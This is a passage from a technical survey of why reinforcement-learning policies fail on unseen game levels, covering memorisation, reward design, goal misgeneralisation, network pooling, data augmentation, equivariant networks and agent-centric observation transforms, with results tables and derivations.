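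The policy could identify the level from its background artwork or from its layout, for example if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. Hiding the artwork still leaves the layout visible. Memory makes the problem harder, because a policy may need past observations to track objects that have left the screen, and those observations also help it identify the level.

Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy which uses only its knowledge of the current state may score lower on the training levels than one which also identifies the level. They then tested this in CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points. They used 500 training levels, 256 million frames of training and a network with recurrent memory:

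| Training method | Score on the 500 levels | Score on new levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 levels, standard | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| 500 levels, penalty on large weights | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| 500 levels, penalty and randomly masked patches | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| 500 levels, ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The policy trained on unlimited levels performed best on new levels and worst on the 500. It was also more cautious. On the 500 levels, it took 4.65 steps longer than the standard policy to reach the coin, in episodes that average 45 to 50 steps. On new levels, where the standard policy could not rely on memorisation, the difference was only 1.51 steps. Both differences varied widely between levels, but speed-running would produce this pattern.

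The paper proposes an ensemble as a remedy. It splits the 500 levels into groups and gives each group its own action layer on top of a shared network. The agent chose its actions using the average of the groups' action probabilities, so a shortcut that worked in only one group's levels tended to be outweighed by the other groups. Scores on new levels were lower when each group's policy collected its own experience instead.

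Bertran and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the expected difference between a policy's return on n training levels and its return on all levels. The bound rises with the mutual information between the policy and its training levels, which measures how much the policy reveals about the levels used to train it. If that information stays fixed, the bound is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many levels halve it. But if the policy stores a fixed amount about every level, the mutual information grows in proportion to n and the bound doesn't shrink, so more levels are only guaranteed to help if the policy stores less about each one as levels are added.

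The measured gap in CoinRun shrank faster than 1/√n. In Cobbe and colleagues' IMPALA results, it fell from 18.9 points with 500 levels to 6.9 with 2,000, whereas 1/√n scaling would only have halved it. This would be consistent with policies storing less about each level as the number of levels grows, but an upper bound cannot confirm that they do. The bound also does not show how many levels are enough.

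### Not knowing what to do after a wrong guess

Even a policy that has learned useful general skills will sometimes have to guess on a new level. Training on familiar levels gives it little practice at recovering from a wrong guess. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, demonstrated this with a game based on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The agent sees one picture and names the type of clothing. A correct answer ends the episode. After a wrong answer, the agent loses a point and has to answer again for the same picture.

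DQN, a standard algorithm, learned to give the same answer every time it saw the same picture. Its answers were right on the training pictures, but on a new picture it either answered correctly at once or repeated the same mistake until the episode ended. Even completely random guessing finds the right answer eventually, as Rahme (2022) points out in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*. Two simple changes improved the test score without affecting the training score. One made the agent guess at random after a first mistake, and the other made it try its answers from most to least likely.

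The same thing can happen in a maze. Suppose a new level has two doors and only one leads out. Based on the levels used in training, the probability that the left door leads out is 0.6, and the probability that the right door does is 0.4. The policy loses 1 point for each wrong try, and the episode ends when it reaches the exit or after 20 tries.

| Policy | Return if left is correct | Return if right is correct | Expected return |
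| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always try left | 0 | −20 | −8.00 |
| Pick at random each time, left with probability 0.55 | −0.82 | −1.22 | −0.98 |
| Try left, then right if it fails | 0 | −1 | −0.40 |

The first policy has the better opening guess and by far the worst return. The third needs memory, or an observation that shows which door has failed. Without either, a policy does best to randomise. If it picks left with probability p on every try, its expected number of mistakes is

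0.6(1 − p)/p + 0.4p/(1 − p),

ignoring the limit of 20 tries, which makes almost no difference here. The minimum is at p/(1 − p) = √(0.6/0.4), or p ≈ 0.55. Ghosh and colleagues derive the general rule, which is to choose each answer with probability proportional to the square root of the belief in it.

On the training levels, a policy that has memorised the right door gets a return of 0 with its first choice. All three ways of behaving then score the same, so training doesn't favour the one that copes best with a mistake. This may also partly explain why greedy Procgen policies can score below chance.

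A game can show everything on the screen and still be partially observable in effect, because the training levels are too few to determine what the picture implies. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Many versions of the game, M, are consistent with the training data D. At the start of each episode, one version is drawn from the distribution P(M | D), and the agent has to play without observing which. If the prior over games is correct, a policy's expected return in this constructed problem equals its expected return at test time.

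A policy that is optimal for one of the possible games can provably do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy for the whole distribution of games. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail just as badly. A good policy should move decisively through a familiar corridor and explore only where it is unsure.

Their training method, LEEP, approximates this with four PPO policies, each trained on a different random sample of the training levels. A penalty discourages each policy from straying far from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 Procgen levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell below that of the untrained policy during training, while LEEP's did not. Training four policies without the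 penalty improved on PPO by less than LEEP did. These results fit the theory, but the penalty could also help by making each policy less specialised, so the results don't show how much of the failure comes from unhandled uncertainty.

### Value estimates and narrow experience

Algorithms such as A2C and PPO often use most of the same network to estimate the expected return and to choose actions. Estimating the return can require details that aren't needed to choose an action. Suppose two CoinRun levels begin with the same empty stretch of ground, but the coin is 20 steps away in one and 60 in the other. The best action at the start of both levels is to run right, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns are 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2 and 10 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 5.5. To estimate both accurately, the network has to tell the levels apart, perhaps by their backgrounds, and the policy can then learn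 to use the same cues through the shared layers.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021) designed a method to prevent this, which Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Look where you look!* The method separates the part of the network that chooses actions from the part that estimates returns. An additional training objective removes information from the action-choosing part if only the return estimate needs it.

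Narrow experience is another possible cause. A policy generates its own training data, so as it settles on a route it sees less and less of the rest of the level. Zhang and colleagues note that such a policy can perform badly in unfamiliar states, which looks like overfitting. The policy that got stuck when it started from a new cell is a likely example. But wider experience of the same levels did not prevent memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues started every training episode from a random cell, test scores improved a little, but the networks could still fit small sets of random-reward levels almost perfectly.

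### A reward that favours speed

Sometimes the policy learns exactly what the reward asks for, and the result is too specialised for other levels. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, studied this in the racing simulator TORCS. Earlier work by Verma and colleagues (2018) had found that neural policies crashed on new tracks, while policies written as short programs completed them. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They trained neural policies with the reward

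β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and the new ones used β = 0.5. When the car points straight along the track, the reward reduces to V(β − |d|), so driving faster pays only if |d| is less than β. Halving β therefore halves the distance from the centre line at which speed still pays.

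| Track | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G-Track-1 (training) | 0:54 per lap | 1:17 per lap |
| G-Track-2 (new) | All crashed, after 1,608 m on average | 76% finished, 1:48 per lap |
| E-Road (new) | All crashed, after 1,902 m on average | 69% finished, 1:54 per lap |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:49 per lap | 2:24 per lap |
| Alpine-2 (new) | All crashed, after 1,688 m on average | 100% finished, 3:13 per lap |
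| Ruudskogen (new) | All crashed, after 3,232 m on average | 100% finished, 2:46 per lap |

The percentages leave out policies that never learned to complete their training track. Only 13 of the 30 policies trained on G-Track-1 learned to complete it, and only 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg. The figures for β = 1 come from three models per training track in the earlier work, so the two groups are not closely matched. Even so, a change from no finishers to a clear majority is hard to attribute to chance. The change required no new tracks or sensors, but it made laps on the training track slower.

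### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

A driving policy that crashes in testing has lost the skill it showed in training. Other policies keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so a policy that has learned to reach the coin earns the same reward as one that has learned to reach the right-hand end. If a tester moves the coin to the middle of the level, the second policy may dodge every enemy, run past the coin and finish at the far end. The tester can't distinguish this from clumsy play by the low test score alone.

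In Zhang and colleagues' random-reward experiment, one policy similarly combined memorisation with a more general skill. It had memorised which objects were valuable in each of 1,000 training mazes, which did not help on new levels. It had also learned to navigate, and could reach the valuable objects in a training maze from starting points it had not practised.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals policies adopt when the training reward fits more than one. In mazes of 8 by 8 cells, they trained 12 policies on a single goal and 96 on one goal followed by another. Each goal was to reach an object of a given shape and colour, such as a red cross. They then put each policy in new mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

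The policies chose between objects consistently enough that a model giving each object a single score per policy correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs it had not been fitted to. Shape generally mattered more than colour, so a policy trained on a red cross would tend to prefer a black cross to a red ring. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the two goals shared no feature. When they did share one, the policy came to value it more and learned less about the new feature.

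Brown and Young fitted a small mathematical model to these preferences. In a simplified version, each feature has a salience, and training on an object raises the value of each of its features in proportion to the square of that feature's salience. If shape has a salience of 2 and colour 1, then when a policy trains on a red cross, four fifths of the added value goes to "cross" and one fifth to "red". A model fitted only to single-stage policies also predicted the preferences of two-stage policies well. The evidence comes from one type of network in one type of maze, with a single run for each training sequence. The preference for shape may well be specific to convolutional networks.

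### Which causes a change of view can remove

A policy can still recognise levels when the picture is centred on the agent. If the whole map is visible, the centred picture contains every wall and object that the static one did. Any benefit must come from making similar situations look alike, so that what the policy learns in one place applies in another.

Cropping the observation to the few cells around the player removes information, so a policy without memory has to treat two levels identically when those cells match. Cropping also removes a scoreboard in the corner of the screen. But it keeps any misleading details near the player, and a policy with memory may still identify the level after a few steps. In RandomMazes, policies trained with cropping on the fewest levels still had a large generalisation gap.

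A better view can reduce a policy's uncertainty, but the policy must still learn how to act under the uncertainty that remains. Suppose the view raises the belief that the left door is correct from 0.6 to 0.95. A policy that always tries the left door then has an expected return of −1, while one that switches after a failure has an expected return of −0.05. Cropping the view could even make value estimates worse. If the coin is out of sight, the network can no longer use its distance to predict the return, and may rely more on accidental cues such as the background.

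Switching to agent-centric observations cannot correct a reward that favours reckless driving. The TORCS policies received readings from the car's own sensors under both versions of the reward, so the difference between them came from the reward alone. Agent-centric observations also generally cannot resolve which goal the designer meant. CoinRun already keeps the character in the middle of the picture, yet "go to the coin" and "go right" describe what earned the reward equally well. Rotating the picture to match the agent's heading could help with a mistake like the always-left policy's, because an object to the left on the map would then appear in different parts of the picture as the agent turned.

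## Network designs and augmentation that reduce dependence on screen position

An agent-centric view makes similar situations look alike before the image reaches the network. Designers can pursue the same aim without changing the view, either by building a network that responds to an object the same way wherever it appears or by training an ordinary network on shifted copies of each image. If either method raises scores on unseen levels, that is also evidence that dependence on screen position causes some of the failures.

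### How flattening ties a response to a place

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces C feature maps, each H cells high and W cells wide, and write F(c, i, j) for the value of map c at row i and column j. The usual network flattens the maps, and each unit in the fully connected layer then computes

h = b + Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j w(c, i, j) F(c, i, j),

with a separate weight w for every map and every position. Take maps of 7 by 7 cells, one of which gives a high value wherever a key appears. A key in the top left corner affects h through w(key, 1, 1), and a key in the bottom right corner affects it through w(key, 7, 7).

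Training also adjusts each of these weights separately, in proportion to the feature value it multiplies, so w(key, 7, 7) changes only on images with something like a key in that corner. If no training level has one there, the weight stays near its random starting value. A key in that corner of a new level then changes the policy's output in an arbitrary way, even though the convolutional layers detected it correctly.

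Global average pooling replaces each map with its average,

g(c) = (1 / (H × W)) Σ_i Σ_j F(c, i, j),

and the next layer computes h = b + Σ_c v(c) g(c). This is the same as forcing w(c, i, j) to equal v(c) / (H × W) at every position. Every key in every training image now trains the same weight, v(key), and moving the key leaves g(key) unchanged as long as the key stays on the screen.

The average discards the key's position relative to the player, which the policy needs, because g(key) is the same whether the key is to the player's left or right. The convolutional layers therefore have to detect this relation before the pooling, for example with a filter that responds to "key to the left of the player". A deep network can do this because each layer draws on a wider area of the image than the one before. Each value in the last maps of the IMPALA network can depend on the whole 64 by 64 image.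 In Nature-CNN, the three-layer network from DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, each value depends on a patch of only 36 by 36 pixels. If the key and the player are further apart than that, the pooled output of Nature-CNN carries almost no information about which side the key is on.

### Pooling in the IMPALA network

The IMPALA network has 15 convolutional layers with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that training signals reach the early layers more easily. It generalised better than a three-layer network in CoinRun, and many Procgen studies use it. But it still flattens its last feature maps and feeds them to a fully connected layer, which holds 84% of the 626,256 weights in the standard-size network.

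Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (*Impoola*, 2025) found this by accident. While experimenting with a method that removes weights from a network, they removed nearly all the weights from that layer, and the agent still performed well. They then added global average pooling to IMPALA and called the result Impoola.

They trained PPO on 200 easy levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, for 25 million steps and with five random seeds per game. The largest pooled network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest flattened one, with 35% fewer weights. The pooled network in this comparison had four times the standard number of filters per layer and the flattened one three times, so some of the gain may come from the extra width. However, the pooled network also did better on unseen levels when both had double width, while the two were close on the training levels. These are the double-width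 networks:

| | Flattened (IMPALA) | Pooled (Impoola) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values entering the fully connected layer | 4,096 | 64 |
| Weights in that layer | 1,048,832 | 16,640 |
| Weights in the whole network | 1,441,680 | 409,488 |
| Share of weights in that layer | 72.75% | 4.06% |
| Multiply-and-add operations per image | 118.26 million | 117.23 million |

Pooling saves memory but almost no computing time, because the convolutional layers do nearly all the arithmetic.

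In the hard setting, with 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, the pooled network scored higher on the training levels as well as on unseen ones. The advantage also held when training drew on the full range of levels, and when DQN replaced PPO. The 17% figure is an aggregate over games, so pooling may not help in every game.

### Less dependence on position, or just fewer weights

The pooled network might generalise better because its responses depend less on screen position, or simply because a small layer is easier to train.

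Trumpp and colleagues measured dependence on position in BigFish, in which the player is a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. They took images with the player near the centre, moved all the fish together by up to 8 pixels in each direction over an unmoving background, and calculated

s = Σ_a |π(a | original image) − π(a | shifted image)|.

The score s is 0 if the action probabilities stay the same and at most 2. The fish keep their arrangement, so the best action should hardly change. But the flattened network's action probabilities changed substantially, while the pooled network's stayed fairly stable. Some dependence on screen position remains even with pooling. Convolutional layers usually pad the image with zeros, and these zeros can make a filter's output depend on where it is applied.

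The maps of s cover one game and don't show that lower sensitivity caused the higher scores. The ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of the design at a time, are more informative. One variant replaced the average with a learned weighted sum,

g(c) = Σ_i Σ_j u(c, i, j) F(c, i, j).

One variant has a fully connected layer exactly as small as Impoola's, but its output still depends on position. It was highly sensitive to shifts and scored substantially worse than the versions with averaging, so a small layer alone cannot explain the gain. Another variant averaged each map down to 2 by 2 cells, which preserves rough positions. In games without a centred view, it scored higher than the flattened network but lower than full pooling.

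The best evidence for the "fewer weights" explanation comes from Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, for 200 million steps on 20 Atari games, with five seeds. Widening the whole IMPALA network lowered its scores, and widening only the first fully connected layer to reach the same total number of weights lowered them almost as much. That layer also had the most dormant units, whose output is almost always close to zero.

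Sokar and Castro compared several ways to help larger networks learn. Removing 90% of the weights from the layer that connects the convolutional layers to the fully connected ones helped more than removing them throughout the network. Global average pooling beat this and every other method they tried. They conclude that making this connection small and well structured lets larger networks learn. In their Atari experiments, they trained and tested on the same games, with no unseen levels, so better transfer to new levels cannot explain those gains.

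The two studies' results differ in places. Removing weights helped on Atari but did not help Trumpp and colleagues on Procgen, perhaps because researchers developed the method for algorithms like DQN, not PPO. Pooling improved Nature-CNN on Atari but not on Procgen, where Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the pooled version, with only 96,688 weights, was too small. Another reason could be that Nature-CNN's last values each depend on a narrow patch of the screen, although this did not prevent a gain on Atari. By contrast, *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) proposes a shallow Atari network that takes local maxima of its final features but then flattens them, so it keeps separate weights for each position.

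The Atari gains are compatible with both explanations, because sharing weights across positions can speed up learning even when there are no unseen levels. A weight trained on keys across the whole screen gets more training than one trained only on keys in one corner. The learned-sum variant is the best evidence that position itself matters, but it is one design tested on ten games.

### Smaller gains where the view is already centred

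In four Procgen games, CaveFlyer, CoinRun, Jumper and Ninja, the player stays at a fixed point in the picture. Pooling helped least in such games. Across the ten games of the ablation study, the flattened network outperformed the pooled one only in CoinRun and Ninja, mainly early in training, and had no advantage in CaveFlyer. In the hard setting, the pooled network caught up in the games with a fixed player position as the flattened network stopped improving on unseen levels.

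We should expect this if dependence on screen position causes part of the failure. In a centred view, each screen position corresponds to a fixed displacement from the player. A weight for the cells just right of the centre therefore responds to whatever is just to the player's right, which is useful in every level. In a static view, the same weight responds to whatever is at one spot on the map, which may be useful in only one level. Flattening is therefore much less harmful when the view is centred, and pooling can even discard useful information.

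The evidence is indirect because Trumpp and colleagues did not test the same game in both views, and the centred games differ from the others in more than the camera. CoinRun, Jumper and Ninja, for example, are all platform games. A better test would train flattened and pooled networks on both a static and a centred version of one game. If position is the problem, centring should help the flattened network more than the pooled one.

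### Teaching the same thing with shifted images

Data augmentation changes the training images rather than the network's design. To shift images randomly, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) add 12 pixels to each side of the 64 by 64 image and cut a new 64 by 64 window from a random place in the result (*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*). This moves the picture by up to 12 pixels in each direction, giving 625 possible positions. They call the operation "crop", but it keeps most of the image and doesn't depend on where the player is, unlike cropping the view to the player's surroundings.

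*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) introduced RAD, a method that trains on images altered by augmentations such as random crops and colour changes. The paper separates two effects of a random crop, which hides a strip along the border and moves the rest of the image. In tests on BigFish, StarPilot and Jumper, RAD outscored ordinary PPO trained on twice as many levels.

Raileanu and colleagues show that this simple approach conflicts with how PPO works. PPO compares the probability that the current policy gives an action with the probability it had when the agent took that action:

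ratio = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o).

PPO's update uses a ratio: the current policy's probability of an action divided by the probability under the policy that collected the data. Before any update the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. RAD, however, computes the numerator from an altered image f(o) instead of the original image o. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 60% on the original and 10% on a shifted copy, the ratio is 1/6 although the policy has not changed. The update then uses a wrong estimate, and with some augmentations PPO failed to learn a good policy.

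Their alternative, DrAC, calculates the usual PPO objective on the original images and adds two penalties:

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α (G_π + G_V),

G_π = KL[π(a | o), π(a | f(o))],

G_V = (V(o) − V(f(o)))².

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and V is the network's estimate of the return. The penalties push the network to give the same action probabilities and the same return estimate for both versions of the image. DrQ, an earlier method by Kostrikov and colleagues, applies this idea only to the value estimates.

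The table shows average scores over all 16 Procgen games and ten seeds, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 100. Except in the row for random shifts, each game used the augmentation that worked best for it.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DrAC, random shifts in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| RAD | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| DrAC, policy penalty only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
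| DrAC, value penalty only | 108.2 | 115.4 |

Random shifts alone account for most of the gain. The difference between RAD and DrAC is uncertain because the standard deviations are about 10 points.

Random shifts were the best of eight augmentations in nine of the 16 games, and none of those nine is among the four with a fully centred view. Nine games chosen at random would leave out all four only about 2% of the time. This resembles the pattern in the Impoola results, which came from a different method. It has the same weakness, because the centred games may share some other feature that makes shifts less useful.

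A centred view spares the network from having to learn about shifts. With random-shift augmentation, it has to learn from many examples that its output should stay the same when the image moves. It learns this only approximately, and only for shifts of up to 12 pixels, less than a fifth of the screen's width. Calculating the penalties also takes extra passes through the network. But augmentation doesn't require knowing the player's location, and it adds no computation after training.

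Random shifts and pooling both rely on absolute position not mattering, which is wrong if, for example, an invisible hazard always occupies one part of the screen. Other augmentations can cause worse errors. Mirroring the image without swapping the left and right actions gives the agent credit for moving left when it should move right.

### Building in rotations and reflections

A network can handle mirror images correctly if its actions change along with the picture. Suppose that a symmetry turns each state s into Ls and each action a into Ka. An equivariant policy satisfies

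π(Ka | Ls) = π(a | s).

Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, build this into the weights. They start with any weight matrix W and average it over the group G of symmetries:

S(W) = (1 / |G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g.

Consider a cart that has to balance a pole. In a simplified version, the inputs are the pole's angle and its angular velocity, and the outputs are scores for "push left" and "push right". A mirror image reverses the signs of both inputs and swaps the outputs. If the rows of W are (a, b) for left and (c, d) for right, the averaged matrix has the rows

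((a − c)/2, (b − d)/2) and ((c − a)/2, (d − b)/2).

One row is the negative of the other, so the layer has two independent numbers instead of four. What the network learns about a pole falling left also applies, in reverse, to a pole falling right.

Built-in mirror symmetry would address the always-left policy's mistake. Each of that policy's test levels is the mirror image of a training level, so a symmetric network that learned to walk left in training would have to walk right when the key was on the right, provided that the artwork and rules were symmetrical too. Pooling alone could not guarantee this, because a policy that always walks left already ignores position.

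Van der Pol and colleagues tested their networks on pole balancing, Pong and a small grid world in which the agent chases prey. The networks learned faster than ordinary ones in all three. They also learned faster than networks trained with augmentation in Pong, the only one of the three where the researchers made that comparison. In Breakout the advantage was much smaller. The grid world already centred the view on the agent, so the built-in rotations helped even after centring. But the researchers measured learning speed and did not test the networks on unseen levels.

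Theoretical work also mainly concerns how much experience is needed. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) argues that, for a simple table-based learner, the relevant problem size is the number of groups of equivalent state–action pairs, not the number of individual pairs. With four rotations, there are roughly a quarter as many groups as pairs. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds in which the savings grow with the number of equivalent versions of each situation.

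Exact symmetry can also guarantee good performance on new orientations, but only if every part of the system respects it. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares models that predict the effects of actions, each combined with a planner that uses its predictions to choose actions. Across five pairs of models, the ordinary models' angle error rose by an average of 9.57 degrees at unseen orientations, while the equivariant models' error showed no clear change (−0.97 degrees, within the margin of error). The equivariant models' error changed by less than 0.0001 degrees when the planner was also equivariant, but by more when it was not.

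On games with varied levels, the benefit depends on whether the symmetry is real. Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara (2024), in *SiT*, compared an ordinary convolutional network with one of similar size that has rotations and reflections built in. They also tested their own design, SiT, a network that combines information from different image patches in such a way that turning the whole image by 90 degrees leaves the output unchanged. The scores are percentages of the achievable range on new levels, averaged over four seeds:

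| Game | Ordinary network | Equivariant network | SiT | Network nine times as large, with augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaveFlyer | 4.0 | 13.4 | 59.7 | 18.0 |
| StarPilot | 36.3 | 28.1 | 31.3 | 44.6 |
| FruitBot | 70.8 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 85.8 |
| Chaser | 10.6 | 13.6 | 35.6 | 44.6 |
| Average | 30.4 | 29.8 | 49.1 | 48.2 |

CaveFlyer is the only one of these games with a strong rotational symmetry. The player steers a ship that turns and flies along its own heading, so the right action stays the same when the whole picture rotates. Ignoring the picture's orientation therefore has much the same effect as rotating the view to match the ship's heading. In CaveFlyer, SiT scored more than three times as high as the much larger network, whose training included rotated images. In StarPilot and FruitBot, where enemies and obstacles come from a fixed direction, the equivariant network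 did worse than the ordinary one. SiT, a modified transformer, also runs two to five times slower than a comparable standard transformer.

Enforcing a symmetry that holds almost everywhere can still hurt performance. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied a grid world in which the agent observed only its own coordinates and the goal's. Without obstacles, rotating these by 90 degrees would rotate the best route too, but the grid contained fixed obstacles that the observation left out. As the number of obstacles increased, the strictly equivariant learner got worse much faster than an ordinary one.

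They prove an upper bound on the damage. Let δ be the largest error that the false symmetry causes in one step of estimating returns. The error in the optimal value estimates is then at most

δ / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a one-step error of 0.1 can grow to as much as 10 and affect estimates far from the obstacle. In this grid world, the problem comes from partial observability. If the observation had included the obstacles, rotating it would have rotated them too, and the symmetry would have held.

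Chang and colleagues address this by training two models to predict the next state, one equivariant and one unrestricted. Where the two predictions differ unusually strongly, the agent switches to an unrestricted value network. In the grid world, this method matched strict equivariance when there were no obstacles and beat every alternative when there were many. However, the extra networks lengthen training, and the method helps little when something breaks the symmetry everywhere. They give gravity as an example, which suggests that built-in rotational equivariance would help little in a platform game like CoinRun.

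### Learning which parts of the image to ignore

None of these methods removes the irrelevant parts of the image. To remove them, some researchers train a separate network to output a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and multiply the image by it. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that this network may hide the wrong things on a new level, because it learns from the same few levels as the policy and its output for each pixel can depend on the entire image. The policy then receives an image unlike any it trained on. They make the same criticism of methods that learn a compressed description of the observation.

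Their own method moves the mask inside the policy network. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of tokens, each containing a list of features and its position on the screen. The tokens then pass through attention layers, in which each token collects information from the others. For every pair of tokens i and j, the network calculates a probability of keeping the connection and draws a mask value M(i, j) of 0 or 1. In the first attention layer, this decision depends only on those two tokens, so an unfamiliar object elsewhere on the screen cannot affect it. Later layers can use more of the image, but only through the connections that the earlier layers kept.

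Information can also travel indirectly, from one token to another and then onwards. The method therefore counts all the open paths from input to output, |A|, and divides by the largest possible number, μ. Training adds the penalty

(α − |A| / μ)²,

averaged over the random masks. The researchers set α to 0.05, which pushes the network to keep 5% of the possible paths.

They tested ten Procgen games with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and ten seeds. Here are seven of the ten:

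| Game | Convolutional network, unseen | Attention, unseen | Attention with pixel mask, unseen | Sparse masked attention, unseen | Sparse masked attention, training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigFish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 | 26.51 |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 | 13.24 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 | 9.33 |
| StarPilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 | 48.61 |
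| CoinRun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 | 9.51 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 | 8.36 |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 | 9.77 |

Sparse masked attention had the highest score on unseen levels in nine of the ten games. In CoinRun, the only one of the ten with a fully centred view, the convolutional network scored higher, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

Better generalisation explains only part of these gains. In Chaser, the sparse masks raised the attention network's score on the training levels from 3.19 to 9.33, so they also made the game much easier to learn. In Maze, the policies still fail on nearly half of the new levels, and their score of 5.41 is only slightly higher than the score of about 5 for a policy trained with the screen hidden. The Heist score of 4.12 is above Keshari's random floor of 3.15, which the convolutional network did not reach, but it is less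 than half the training score.

Horsch and colleagues expected this difference between games. In Dodgeball, the player can usually choose well from what is nearby, and every degree of sparsity they tried improved the score. In Maze, the correct turn can depend on walls far across the map, and sparsity made little difference. In their example images from Dodgeball, the sparse policy relies mainly on the area around the player, both in a training level and in a new one. The network had in effect learned to crop the image around the player, which a designer could also do in advance.

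## How an observation is made agent-centric

A short program between the game and the network can centre, turn and crop every picture before the policy sees it, without any change to the network or the learning algorithm. Ye and colleagues describe the operations one by one. Together they form a loop that runs at every step of the game:

1. Find the player's position and heading on the map.
2. Shift the picture so that the player is in the centre, and fill the empty space with blank padding.
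3. Turn the picture until the player faces up.
4. Cut out a square around the player, for example 5 by 5 cells, and discard the rest.
5. Give the result to the policy, which chooses an action such as "up" or "right".
6. Turn that action back by the same angle and send it to the game.

Suppose the player faces right and the key is directly below it on the map. Step 3 rotates the picture a quarter turn anticlockwise, so the key now appears to the player's right, and the policy chooses "right". Step 6 rotates this choice a quarter turn clockwise, so the game receives "down". In many games the first press only turns the player. The next picture then shows the key straight ahead, the policy chooses "up", and the game again receives "down". The policy can use the same strategy of turning to face the key and then walking forward, wherever the key is.

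If we number the directions clockwise (up 0, right 1, down 2, left 3), step 6 is a single addition:

game action = (chosen action + heading) mod 4.

Some games don't need it. In MiniGrid, whose actions *BabyAI* (2018) describes, movement is already relative to the player's heading.

Centring without cropping requires a larger picture. On a map of 9 by 9 cells the player may stand in any corner, so the centred picture needs 17 by 17 cells, of which 208 are always padding. Ye and colleagues' network took images of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes a cell about 9 pixels wide in the static picture, 5 in the centred one and 17 in a 5 by 5 crop. The three views therefore also differ in how much detail each object has, unless the designer corrects for it.

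### The same operation on coordinates

Some policies receive a list of objects with coordinates instead of an image. Let φ be the player's heading, measured anticlockwise from the x-axis. An object's relative position is then

p_rel = R(−φ)(p_object − p_agent),

where R(α) rotates a point by the angle α:

R(α)(x, y) = (x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α).

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. If the player is at (2, 2) facing north, so that φ is 90°, and the key is at (1, 5), the difference is (−1, 3). Rotating it by −90° gives (3, 1), which means three cells ahead and one to the left. The formula assumes that y increases upwards. Image rows are usually numbered from the top down, so using row numbers as y would put this key behind the player.

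If the agent has no meaningful heading, making an observation agent-centric only requires subtracting the agent's position. Farama's *Implementing Custom Wrappers*, a tutorial for the Gymnasium programming library, does this in one line of code that returns the target's position minus the agent's.

Velocities need the same subtraction and rotation, plus a correction if the player is turning. In Tag, a chase game that Derstroff and colleagues built, the player can turn up to 22.5° per step. At that rate, a fixed landmark 4 units ahead appears to move sideways at about 1.6 units per step, three times the top speed of any object in the game.

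### Why shifted and turned scenes give the same input

Take a scene, rotate all of it by an angle α and shift it by a vector b. Every position p becomes R(α)p + b, and the player's heading becomes φ + α. The key's new relative position is

R(−φ − α)[(R(α)p_object + b) − (R(α)p_agent + b)]
= R(−φ)R(−α)R(α)(p_object − p_agent)
= R(−φ)(p_object − p_agent).

The subtraction removes the shift, and the two rotations by α cancel. For example, a player at (4, 5) facing east with a key at (7, 6) also gives (3, 1). Derstroff and colleagues prove that the input stays the same under every combination of shifts and rotations. Since the inputs are identical, any policy gives the same action probabilities for both, with no extra training.

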